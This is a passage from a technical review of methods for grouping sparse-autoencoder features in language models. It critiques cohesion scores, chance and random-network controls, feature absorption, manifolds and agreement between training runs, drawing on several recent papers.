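A high cohesion score means that a group's members are alike in the way the formula measures. Researchers usually want to conclude more from it, such as that one way of grouping features is better than another. The few published comparisons support such conclusions only weakly, largely because the same activations often determine both the groups and their scores.

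### The Michael Jordan comparison

In the November 2025 version of the probe-prompting paper, Birardi compared three groupings of 39 features, all from the attribution graph of one prompt about Michael Jordan. The concept-based groups came from the pipeline's roles and names. The cosine groups combined features with similar activations on the seed prompt. The layer-based groups clustered features by layer and influence.

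The concept-based groups scored higher than the cosine groups on peak-token consistency (0.425 against 0.183) and activation similarity (0.762 against 0.130). But the layer-based groups had by far the highest silhouette score, at 0.707, compared with 0.124 for the concept-based groups and −0.386 for the cosine groups.

The win on peak tokens is close to circular. Because the pipeline names Semantic features after their peak tokens, its groups will score higher on shared peaks almost regardless of what the features do. Sorting features by peak token alone would give perfect agreement within every group, including {F4, F5}, the mistaken pair from the invented example. Compared with perfect agreement, 0.425 is low, probably because the pipeline names Say-X features after the word they promote rather than their peak token.

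Group size may also have affected the result. Peak-token consistency probably measures agreement within a group, since averaging a score for each feature would give about the same number for any grouping of the same 39 features. Agreement in a group of n features cannot fall below 1/n, so an average of 0.183 means that at least one cosine group had six or more members. If the concept-based groups were smaller, they had an advantage regardless of their tokens, because their minimum possible scores were higher.

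Activation similarity raises a related doubt. The cosine method groups features with similar activations, so its score of 0.130 would be strangely low if Birardi had measured similarity on the seed prompt. Birardi more likely used activations on the probes, which had shaped the concept-based groups but were never given to the cosine method.

The silhouette scores are harder to interpret. Birardi tuned the cosine groups for silhouette, yet they scored −0.386, which means that a typical feature was closer to another group than to its own. Tuning is very unlikely to have produced such a low score in the space where the clustering took place, so the score was probably computed in a different space, but the paper never clearly states which one.

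A small invented case shows how much the space matters. Two features respond to "basketball", in layers 1 and 20, and two respond to "is", in layers 2 and 21. Suppose features for the same word have identical token lists:

| Grouping | Silhouette by tokens | Silhouette by layer |
|---|---|---|
| By word: {1, 20}, {2, 21} | 1.00 | −0.47 |
| By layer: {1, 2}, {20, 21} | −0.50 | 0.95 |

If Birardi scored all three groupings by layer and influence, the layer-based groups would score highest for the same circular reason that the concept-based groups scored highest on peaks. The cosine groups could also score below zero without being bad. If each grouping was scored in its own space, the three numbers would not be comparable. Either way, 0.707 is not evidence that layers are a better basis for grouping.

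Birardi ran no significance test and used no held-out test set, and the evaluation included the circuits used for tuning. A single circuit can also be misleading even when the measurement is sound. In the 2026 revision, Birardi and Paulo report that the Dallas and Oakland prompts, the pair behind their early analyses of shared features, ranked at about the 93rd percentile among pairs of US states. The averages over all pairs were 10 to 15 percentage points lower than the figures they had first reported for that pair.

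The revision drops the Michael Jordan comparison and lists the lack of a grouping baseline as a limitation, citing the field's lack of a standard method for clustering features. That explains why no single baseline would satisfy everyone, but it is a weak reason for having none. Two months earlier, *ADAG* had compared its method with k-means, Ward linkage and ordinary spectral clustering.

### When good scores conflict

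*ADAG* scores each grouping on silhouette, evenness of group sizes and the share of within-group pairs with opposite effects. The comparison uses the questions about state capitals, with the neurons divided into either 16 or 64 groups. Spectral clustering appears in two versions. The normalised one adjusts for how strongly each neuron is linked to the others, and the unnormalised one does not. These are six of the nine methods:

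| Method | Silhouette, 16 / 64 groups | Size variation, 16 / 64 | Opposite pairs, 16 / 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised (chosen) | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalised | −0.10 / 0.14 | 0.25 / 0.40 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, unnormalised | 0.09 / 0.20 | 1.91 / 3.05 | 1.3% / 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, unnormalised | 0.09 / 0.27 | 1.79 / 2.04 | 0.5% / 5.2% |
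| K-means | −0.06 / 0.02 | 2.97 / 4.16 | 14.4% / 10.3% |
| Ward linkage | −0.08 / −0.05 | 3.28 / 5.18 | 14.6% / 12.4% |

With 64 groups, choosing by silhouette alone would give a grouping that is much harder to read and to steer than the chosen method's. The ordinary mean without normalisation has the best silhouette, 0.27, but its size variation is 2.04. That would be the variation if one group held about 27% of the neurons and the others shared the rest equally. The same calculation for the chosen method gives a largest group of about 6%. The ordinary mean also has 5.2% opposite pairs, while the chosen method has almost none.

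The ranking also depends on the number of groups. With 16 groups, the method that eventually has the highest silhouette score ties with two others at 0.09, only 0.02 above the chosen method. The method with the most evenly sized groups at that number has a negative silhouette score.

The paper chose its method for combining few opposite pairs with balanced and cohesive groups. That is reasonable for steering, but some of the method's advantage follows from how it is defined, because the harmonic mean gives no similarity to a pair whose effects are opposed overall. The definition doesn't explain the whole advantage, since the harmonic mean without normalisation still left 11.7% opposite pairs at 64 groups. K-means and Ward linkage may be at a disadvantage because they normally use straight-line distance, while the silhouette here uses cosine similarity.

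All these silhouette scores are low on a scale that runs to 1, and the comparison covers one dataset, with no margins of error. It is a good reason to reject the groupings with one enormous group, but much weaker evidence that the chosen groups match the model's own divisions, if the model has any.

### How many groups are there?

The number of groups is a choice. *ADAG* uses 64 for the capitals and 20 for a set of prompts about harmful medical advice. The silhouette of its chosen method rises from 0.07 to 0.19 as the number of groups increases from 16 to 64. This doesn't show that 64 is the right number, because smaller groups can be tighter simply by leaving out more of the features that fit poorly.

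Birardi and Paulo looked for a natural number of feature roles. Their pipeline has four, while the clustering methods described earlier preferred 8, 10 or 13. To see how far the roles matched the clusters, they used the adjusted Rand index. It counts the pairs of features that two groupings both put together and corrects for chance:

ARI = (m − E) / ((a + b)/2 − E), where E = ab / P

Here a and b are the numbers of pairs that each grouping puts together, m is the number that both put together, and P is the number of all possible pairs. An index of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the five invented features, the grouping {F1, F2, F3}, {F4, F5} puts four pairs together. The grouping {F1, F2}, {F3}, {F4, F5} puts two pairs together, both of which are also together in the first grouping. With ten possible pairs, E is 0.8 and the index is 1.2/2.2, or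 about 0.55.

For the roughly 8,000 real features, the four roles scored 0.51 against four k-means clusters and 0.62 against the ten or so clusters from the penalised statistical model. The higher score for the finer clusters fits Birardi and Paulo's view of the roles as a simplification. But the clustering used the same six measurements as the rules that define the roles, so some agreement was likely. With so many features, an index of about 0.5 also means substantial disagreement, far more than one misplaced feature.

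Agreement with four clusters was 0.60 for products, 0.50 for books, 0.35 for US states and 0.24 for paintings. The low value for US states is awkward because Birardi and Paulo developed the method on prompts about state capitals. They attribute the low value to the larger share of features that the fallback rule assigns to the Dictionary role.

The preference for ten clusters also needs caution. The statistical model describes each cluster as a smooth, bell-shaped cloud, but several measurements are shares of four or five probes and can take only a few values on any one prompt. The model may have used extra clusters to fit those separate values. Even if we were sure of the number of roles, we still wouldn't know whether "Texas" or "Say (Austin)" is a good group, because the pipeline forms those groups by name within a role.

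The roles may also depend on the exact thresholds, and the revision contradicts itself about whether this was tested. In the limitations section, Birardi and Paulo call threshold sensitivity "unmeasured" and say they ran no formal test with changes of 10% to 20%. In the appendix, they report that they moved each of the four main thresholds by 10% and that between 0.05% and 1.5% of features changed role. Among features very close to a threshold, fewer than 4% did. The limitation was probably written before that test, although it still holds for changes of 20%.

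Part of this stability may come from the coarse measurements. If functional confidence is a share of five probes, moving its threshold from 0.90 to 0.81 or 0.99 changes nothing, because no share lies between 0.8 and 1. Stability also can't rule out a consistent mistake. If F4 and F5 had the same role and name, they would stay together under any small threshold change, whether or not they belonged together.

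### Comparing a score with chance

A score is easier to interpret next to the scores of groups that chance could have produced. One way to get those is to shuffle. The researcher keeps the number and sizes of the groups, assigns the features to them at random, recalculates the score and repeats this many times. With R shuffles, of which h score at least as high as the real grouping, the estimated probability of doing so well by chance is:

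p = (1 + h) / (1 + R)

Keeping the sizes fixed matters because most cohesion measures favour small groups. The five invented features can be divided into a group of three and a group of two in only ten ways, so every arrangement can be tried. The real grouping, {F1, F2, F3}, {F4, F5}, has the highest token overlap, 0.44 averaged over the four within-group pairs. The next best, {F1, F2}, {F3, F4, F5}, has 0.27. An arrangement chosen at random would therefore score as high as the real one with probability 0.1, the lowest value possible with only ten arrangements. The real grouping scores highest even though it contains the mistaken group.

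A stricter shuffle only exchanges features that are alike in other ways, such as layer and token frequency. Layer matters because Foote and colleagues found that token lists describe early neurons much better than late ones. Token frequency matters because two features that peak on "is" will share tokens more often than two that peak on rarer words. In the example, F4 and F5 peak on a function word and the other three peak on content words. If the shuffle can only exchange features within those two classes, it always reproduces the original grouping, so the original grouping's score is no better than chance. The original grouping scored higher than the other arrangements entirely because it separates function words from content words.

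In a real dictionary, where hundreds of features peak on function words, the matched shuffle would be more informative. It would show whether F4 and F5 overlap more than two such features usually do. But too much matching makes the test useless. If a researcher exchanged only features with the same peak token, a group of features for "Texas" could never score higher than its shuffles, however good the group was.

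A grouping gains an advantage when a researcher picks it and scores it on the same text. Holding out text removes this advantage, but shuffling doesn't. The researcher builds the groups from one part of the corpus, fixes them, and calculates the score on the rest. For probe prompts, this means keeping back some of the probes or, better, whole prompts about other subjects. A group that formed from a few accidental activations should lose most of its cohesion on the held-out text.

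The revision includes something close to a test on new prompts. For features that appeared in the graphs of two subjects from the same domain, Birardi and Paulo checked whether the pipeline put them in the same supernode both times:

| Outcome | US states | Products | Paintings | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group | 76.6% | 65.2% | 71.0% | 47.5% |
| Suitable change | 16.2% | 16.5% | 9.9% | 12.8% |
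| Inconsistent | 7.3% | 18.4% | 19.1% | 39.7% |

A change of group is suitable if it follows the new answer, as when a feature moves from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". The results for US states are encouraging, although the method was developed on those same prompts. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the rate of inconsistency is high for books because their program has difficulty matching literary names. The features that keep their group are usually for prepositions, verbs of being and the wording of the task, which nearly every prompt in a domain shares. The figures are therefore weaker evidence about groups for particular subjects, such as "Texas".

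### Features from an untrained network

Shuffling the groups and testing on held-out text both use the same features. A more radical control replaces the model with an untrained one. If the untrained model's features score as well as the trained model's, the score can't be evidence of anything the trained model learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for single features, using the open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on three kinds of random model. The first was the model before training. In the other two, random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the trained weights, either throughout the model or everywhere except the layers that turn tokens into vectors and back. As another control, they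 fed a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even when the same token was repeated.

To score a feature, Heap and colleagues had one language model describe it from texts that activate it. The judge then read texts with some tokens marked and used the description to decide whether the feature was active on those tokens. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with inconsistent token vectors scored close to chance. In the smallest models, features from the random versions scored noticeably lower than those from the trained versions. The small-model result agrees with earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who could tell trained from random one-layer models by such scores.

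The control suggests that random models do so well because every "Texas" still starts from the same vector, and the random layers seem to preserve enough of it for an autoencoder to find a "Texas" feature. Heap and colleagues consider two explanations. One is that language already has the sparse structure that autoencoders are designed to find, and random layers preserve it. The other is that the random layers add some of that structure. The researchers use toy models to show that both explanations are plausible, but leave the question open.

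They did find a difference in how many tokens each feature responds to. They measured this by the entropy of its activation:

H = −Σₜ p(t) log p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation, over its top texts, that falls on token t. A feature active only on "Texas" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over five tokens has an entropy of 2.32 with a base-2 logarithm. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random models it tended to be lower, and the features did not become more complex with depth. The judge's scores did not reflect this difference because a feature that activates on only one word is very easy to describe.

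The result does not show that the features of trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues accept that some of these features clearly come from learned computation, but object that an average score can't identify which ones. They also point out that a random network performs a simple computation, preserving its input, and that an autoencoder may be describing that computation correctly.

In a later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with these parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of changing specific facts in the model, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72. The interpretability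 scores come from single runs, so the 0.03 gap could be noise.

The versions are not equally random. In one, training could move each decoder direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. That leaves room for learning, since such a vector can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to the start. The version with a fixed encoder is more relevant to token lists, because the encoder determines where a feature fires. Training could adjust only that version's firing threshold and decoder, and the results were still competitive with full training.

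Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check which ones the autoencoders recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. But three of the four designs found only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth found 43%. Groups built from such a dictionary could be very cohesive and still leave out most of what the model represents.

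Both studies scored single features, so applying their results to groups is an inference. Token-based groups seem especially likely to get misleadingly high scores. If random layers preserve token identity, an autoencoder trained on each layer could find its own "Texas" feature. The same token would activate these features most, and their token lists would mostly match. Grouping by overlap would then join them into a nearly perfect "Texas" group, even though the network was never trained. A random network might score higher than a trained one, because the trained network's later features respond to more varied words. Researchers could check this by applying the same grouping method to a randomised copy of the model and comparing the scores layer by layer.

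Some groups should be harder to get from a random network. If the network's token vectors are also random, the vectors for "Monday" and "Tuesday" have nothing in common. A cluster of day-of-the-week features with similar decoder directions, like the one found in a trained model, would then be better evidence of learning than a group of features that all fire on "Monday".

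## What can shared tokens hide about what features represent?

Grouping features by their top-activating tokens can join features that represent different things and separate features that belong together but have no tokens in common. Some of these errors arise because a token list records only part of a feature's behaviour, and others because training divides concepts among features in ways a reader wouldn't expect.

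### What the strongest examples leave out

A feature may fire on thousands of tokens in a large corpus, but its list of top tokens usually comes from the few dozen strongest activations. If F1 also fired weakly on the names of other US states, while F2 fired only on Texas-related tokens, neither their lists nor the overlap between them would show that F1 covers states in general and Texas most strongly. Comparing tokens from several bands of activation strength would reveal the difference.

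The choice of corpus also matters. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, appeared to represent different concepts in different datasets. A dataset contains only some of the things that activate a neuron, so a researcher who uses only one dataset could find a convincing concept and have no reason to doubt it.

Dictionary features should have this problem less often than neurons, because they tend to have fewer unrelated uses. But the feature that fires on both "synergy" and "Michael Jordan" would probably have different top tokens in business news and sports news, and could end up in a different group for each. Building the groups twice, from two very different bodies of text, is an easy way to find such cases.

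### When the strongest activations are the best evidence

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein et al., 2025) gives a reason to trust the highest-ranked tokens. It starts with a known concept, such as joy, and scores each token by the dot product of its activation vector with a direction that represents the concept. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that handles text and images, many tokens inside a joyful passage score no higher than tokens in other texts, but the few highest scores are much more informative about whether a passage is joyful.

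On one image dataset, even the best layers put only about 40% of the scores for parts showing a concept above the 98th percentile of scores from images without it. But most images with the concept had at least one score that high. Goldberg and colleagues therefore used only the highest scores to decide whether a concept was present. They compared this with several alternatives, such as averaging over all tokens or asking the model directly. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found:

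| Dataset | Best alternative | Highest scores only |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Including activations beyond the top 5% to 10% made detection worse. On GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions in text, even the best available signal was poor.

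The proposed explanation is that some attention heads read a concept's direction and write more of it back. If sᵢ is token i's score, such a head changes it to:

sᵢ′ = sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ

The attention weight αᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(γsᵢsⱼ), and λ and γ are positive constants. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, ten tokens with scores of 2, 1 and eight zeros have scores of 2.97, 1.57 and eight of 0.30 after one step. The gap between the top two grows from 1 to 1.39, while the gap between the second and the rest grows from 1 to only 1.27. Over several layers, the scores of a few tokens rise further above the rest. With enough layers, attention would concentrate on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among the high scores would fade, but Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models are too shallow to reach that point.

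This doesn't contradict the BERT study, because Goldberg and colleagues already knew the concept and tested whether a high score showed that it was present. A researcher with a token list has an unlabelled feature and wants to know which concept it represents. The BERT study's main results also use directions that separate labelled examples from other examples, not dictionary features.

A feature's strong activation on a token can also reflect the surrounding passage more than the token itself. If attention concentrates the signal for joy on a few tokens in a happy paragraph, those tokens may not be words like "happy" or "delighted". A token list leaves out the paragraph, so it may not show that the feature represents joy.

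### Causes further back in the text

*ADAG* measures how much of an activation's cause lies near the token where the activation occurs. The experiment used 128 random MLP neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the 20 strongest examples for each neuron in 1,000 web documents, cut to their first 128 tokens. It then calculated how much each earlier token contributed to each activation. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. In later layers, an increasing share of the cause lay in tokens further back.

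The cut at 128 tokens kept the test from detecting any longer dependence, so it may understate the problem. The test also used neurons, so it can't show whether dictionary features depend less or more on distant text. If features gave a similar result, two of them could fire on "Texas" for quite different reasons, neither visible in the token or the few words around it.

For each predicted token in 100 documents, a second experiment identified the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the model's score for the correct token. In the first layer, more than half of these neurons were active at an earlier position than the one where the model made the prediction. This complicates any method that labels an output-promoting feature by looking for a word close to its peak activation.

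### Shared spellings, shared meanings

These invented pairs show how token overlap can go wrong even with accurate lists. The last column uses the threshold of 0.4 from the earlier example:

| Pair | First list | Second list | Jaccard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming pools and billiards | pool, pools, Pool, swimming, lifeguard | pool, pools, Pool, cue, billiards | 0.43 | False group |
| "Small" in English and in French | small, Small, smaller, tiny, little | petit, petite, petits, minuscule, menu | 0 | Missed group |
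| Two features for scientific doubt | error, roughly, margin, about, estimated | may, limits, uncertain, sample, caution | 0 | Missed group |
| Scientific doubt and joy | the, of, that, is, in | the, of, so, is, in | 0.67 | False group |

A word with two meanings produces false groups because the features for each meaning share top tokens, especially when both features fire on several spellings of the word. Counting "pool" and "pools" as one token would help, since the two features' token lists would then share fewer entries. Comparing the passages around those tokens would help more.

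Grouping by shared tokens misses features that represent the same concept when that concept has many words, whether in one language or several. A multilingual feature whose top tokens are "small", "petit", "pequeño", "klein" and "piccolo" shares only one token with the English feature in the table, for a Jaccard index of 0.11. The broader a feature is, the less likely it is to match any narrow feature for the same concept.

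Grouping by shared tokens can miss matches between abstract features or produce false ones. If a feature for doubt has no characteristic word, its strongest activations may fall on different content words in different passages, and it will match no other feature. If they fall on common function words, it may match any other abstract feature that also activates most on those words. Down-weighting common words would remove some of the false matches but would not recover the missed ones.

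In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found a group based on the word "pool" in a dictionary for images, with swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under one general feature. The dictionary came from CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions, and Grandien and colleagues think the shared word led CLIP to represent these scenes similarly. If they are right, the group looks odd to a reader but accurately reflects the model. Extra context would not necessarily separate its members, because the model itself may not fully separate them.

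### One subject divided among features

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied feature splitting, the division of a broad subject among narrower features. They used a task with a right answer, identifying the first letter of a token. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to recognise each letter in Gemma-2-2B, then looked for dictionary features that also recognised it.

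In a dictionary of about 16,000 features for the model's first layer, two features matched the probe for L. One fired on fragments beginning with a lowercase "l", such as "la", and the other on tokens beginning with a capital "L", such as "Louise". To confirm the split, Chanin and colleagues measured how well the best single feature identified a letter, then the best two together, and so on. For L, the second feature raised the F1 score by about 0.08 and each further feature added less than 0.01, whereas one feature was enough for N.

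The two L features share no tokens, so a researcher who groups by overlap will miss their connection. Ignoring case would help only if the same word appeared on both lists, which is unlikely because thousands of tokens begin with L and a short list contains very few of them.

Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because both features are easy to find and describe. They are more concerned about general features with exceptions that nobody would predict.

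### Tokens missing from a general feature

One feature in layer 3 fires on most tokens that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". A feature for variants of that word fires instead. The model can still spell "short", and the probe still detects its first letter.

The "short" feature carried the missing information. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main S feature's similarity. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as the main S feature usually does, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off made the model much less certain of the first letter, while switching off any other feature had little effect. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the feature before switching it off, the effect disappeared.

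They call this absorption and trace it to the penalty on activity. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" by two directions, g and h, at right angles and of length 1. Every "short" token contains both, so its vector is g + h. A dictionary can rebuild the vector from one feature for g and one for h, each with an activation of 1. But if the specific feature's decoder direction is h + δg, with δ between 0 and 1, the general feature needs an activation of only 1 − δ:

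(1 − δ)g + 1 × (h + δg) = g + h

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the total activity is 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest when δ is 1 and the general feature is inactive. Suppose 25% of inputs contain g and 5% contain both. Full absorption reduces the average activity from 0.30 to 0.25. The penalty described at the start also depends on the length of each decoder direction, and h + g is longer than h. With that adjustment, absorption still lowers the average penalty, from 0.30 to about 0.27.

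Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data with four known features, using the same frequencies. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

Absorption can also be partial, so that the learned general feature activates less strongly alongside the specific feature but doesn't drop to zero. When the general feature's true strength varied slightly, its learned version activated at about 1.00 alone and 0.22 alongside the specific feature. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the learned general feature's activation still fell to 0.67 whenever both were present.

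Even partial absorption can distort a token list, because the list ranks tokens by activation. For example, a general feature for Texan cities might fire at 1.00 on "Houston" but at only 0.22 on "Dallas", which also has its own specific feature. "Dallas" may then drop off the general feature's list, leaving the two features with no top tokens in common even though Dallas is a Texan city. Under full absorption, the two features would never fire on the same token, so a search for features that are active together, such as the one O'Neill and colleagues used to find their feature families, would also miss the connection.

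Absorption could also explain how the features for "Digital" helped the model produce a D in the acronym example. They could have absorbed the word's first letter, as the "short" feature did, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### How often does absorption happen?

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens where the probe identified the letter but every main feature for that letter was silent. They counted a token as absorbed if one other feature clearly had the largest effect on the spelling and had at least a small component in the probe's direction:

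absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens that the probe identifies correctly

If the probe identified 1,000 tokens beginning with S and 50 met these conditions, the rate would be 5%.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds for Gemma-2-2B and others for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer features active at once. A researcher who chooses a larger dictionary to get more specific features should therefore expect the general features to fail to activate on more of the tokens they apply to.

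These rates are probably too low because they don't count partial absorption or cases where several features share the missing information. The method also stops working after layer 17 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved information about the first letter to the position where the model gives its answer. All the rates come from spelling, and rates for concepts such as places or emotions could be quite different.

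### Combining features in different ways

If one concept can involve several features, a researcher also has to decide how to combine them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of examples, and a group of features as the set of examples on which all of them fire. In its illustration, three features each fire on every picture of a tiger, but one of them also fires on cars. Requiring all three to fire can exclude the cars, so features that respond to several concepts can together pick out one precisely.

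The same rule fails for split and absorbed features. No token activates both the lowercase and the uppercase L feature, so requiring both would select nothing. A researcher needs the tokens that activate either one. For the absorbed S feature, the set must include tokens that activate the general feature and tokens that activate only the "short" feature. Token overlap can group features but doesn't indicate which rule applies.

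The geometry of a model's activations also limits which concepts can be selected by requiring several features to fire. For features that use a ReLU, Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite combination can select a concept exactly only if no other examples lie inside or on the edge of the region enclosed by the concept's own examples. For example, no such combination could exactly select "Texan cities other than Dallas" if Dallas lay inside the region enclosed by the other Texan cities. The proof concerns what is possible with freely chosen features, not what training usually finds.

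### Features that cover one continuous structure

Days, years and colours have an order or a shape. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week lie around a loop, with similar days close together. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call such curved structures manifolds and ask how a dictionary represents them.

A small set of features could describe the whole loop if all of them fired on every day, in different proportions. At the other extreme, each feature could cover one stretch of the loop and rarely fire with the others, an arrangement Bhalla and colleagues compare to tiles covering a surface. These features would have separate token lists, one with forms of "Monday" and another with forms of "Friday", so no overlap measure would group them.

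They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. The results fell between the two extremes. Reconstructing a structure took many more features than its number of dimensions required, and those features partly duplicated one another. Individual features were still clearly selective. For calendar years, most autoencoders had some features that carried information about the decade and others that responded to the last digit, firing on one year in every ten.

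Features that help to place a year in the same sequence can share few or none of their top tokens. In an invented example where each year is one token, a feature for years ending in 7 might have the top tokens 1957, 1967, 1977, 1987 and 1997, and one for the eighties might have 1983, 1985, 1986, 1987 and 1989. The two lists share one of nine distinct tokens, so their Jaccard index is 0.11. Two features for different last digits would share no tokens.

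Bhalla and colleagues then tested which similarity measures could recover such groups. They took the three best features each for colours, days and temperature and compared all nine with five measures. The share of one feature's activations that coincide with another's was among the two best. The other was a set of couplings from the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It records each feature as sᵢ = 1 when active and −1 when silent, and fits this formula to the data:

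p(s) ∝ exp( Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ )

Here p(s) is the probability of a pattern of active and silent features, and hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features fire together more than the rest of the formula predicts, and negative if they fire together less. A strong coupling of either sign counts as a connection, so features for Monday and Friday can be grouped together because they rarely fire at the same time.

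Detecting a negative coupling between two features takes a lot of text. If two unrelated features each fire on one token in 1,000, they should fire together about once in a million tokens by chance. Even unrelated features would never fire together in about 37% of million-token samples, so finding no overlap in one such sample is weak evidence of a negative coupling. Ten million tokens would give much clearer evidence.

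Decoder similarity and Pearson correlation failed to recover the three groups. Another team did find a day-of-the-week cluster by comparing directions, but that was a hand-picked success in a different model. Nine features are also too few to rank the measures in general. Together, the two results suggest that related features sometimes point in similar directions, but not reliably.

In a larger search, the couplings recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. They also revealed an unexpected group for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing, the kind of abstract concept that token lists capture poorly. Bhalla and colleagues still describe this approach as unreliable, because features that respond to several things obscure which features fire together.

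### Hierarchies with missing links

Researchers could group each general feature with its more specific ones if features formed clean hierarchies. Grandien and colleagues tested whether they do in six kinds of sparse autoencoder, using only images. They linked features by how often one was active when the other was, then checked the links on 500,000 separate images.

A standard autoencoder trained on CLIP gave a hierarchy of about 2,100 features, roughly a third of the dictionary. Related features tended to fall under the same parent, and parents were usually more general than their children. Only about 80 features were at the third level or deeper, compared with over 1,100 for a design that trains the dictionary with several limits on how many features can be active.

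The features' activations fitted the hierarchy less well than their meanings did. Grandien and colleagues expected a general feature to be at least as strong as its specific ones on average, and to rise and fall with them. In the standard autoencoder, the strengths were largely inconsistent. The researchers call this soft absorption because a strong specific feature seems to weaken the general one without turning it off. It resembles the partial absorption in the artificial data and would have the same effect on token lists in text.

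One autoencoder design builds in a hierarchy by fixing each feature's parent and children in advance, so that they are reliably active together. But the parents did not have more general meanings than their children, and many features had no clear meaning. Two features can therefore be active together as a hierarchy requires without one representing a general concept and the other an example of it.

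### Dictionaries from different random starts

Training begins with random numbers, so repeating it on the same data gives a different dictionary. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure how far such dictionaries agree. Their score pairs each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest average similarity:

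agreement = (1/n) × max Σᵢ |aᵢ · bₘ₍ᵢ₎| / ( ‖aᵢ‖ ‖bₘ₍ᵢ₎‖ )

Here n is the number of features in each dictionary, aᵢ is a decoder direction from the first, and bₘ₍ᵢ₎ is its partner in the second. The maximum is over all one-to-one pairings of the features. A score of 1 means the two dictionaries contain the same directions, apart from their order, length and sign.

For dictionaries of 16,384 features from Pythia-160M, the best design reached an average similarity of about 0.80. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so this is close to a best case. They also cite an earlier finding that standard sparse autoencoders can share as little as 30% of their features, though that percentage isn't directly comparable with an average similarity.

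Frequent features agreed much better than rare ones:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A language model also wrote a description of each feature, and the paired descriptions were then rated for similarity from 1 to 10. Pairs with a direction similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3 in a sample of 20. The remaining pairs, about one in six, were in similarity ranges that averaged 4.1 or less, so roughly that share of features had no counterpart with the same meaning in the other dictionary.

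A group is less likely than a single feature to recur in full after retraining. If each member had a five-in-six chance of a close match, independently of the others, all the members of a group of three would recur 58% of the time, and all the members of a group of ten would recur 16% of the time. The members of real groups are unlikely to be independent, and groups for common subjects should recur more often than groups for rare ones. But a researcher who finds ten features for an obscure topic should not expect to find the same ten after retraining.

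Some disagreement between runs may not matter. In an artificial test with 80 true features and room for 160, the learned features matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77. The extra room allowed each run to represent the same true features in a different way. Similarly, Bhalla and colleagues point out that different sets of features can tile the same manifold. One run might have a separate feature for each day of the week, while another has one for Monday and Tuesday, one for Wednesday to Friday and one for the weekend.

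Comparing these features one by one would suggest that the group had not recurred, but pooling the tokens in each group would show that both groups cover the same seven days. Grandien and colleagues report that their hierarchies had similar sizes and numbers of links across three random starts, but similar counts don't establish that the same groups recurred. Comparing pooled tokens would be a better test, provided that the groups weren't formed by token overlap, which would have left the seven single-day features in the first run ungrouped.

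## Does the model use a group as a unit?

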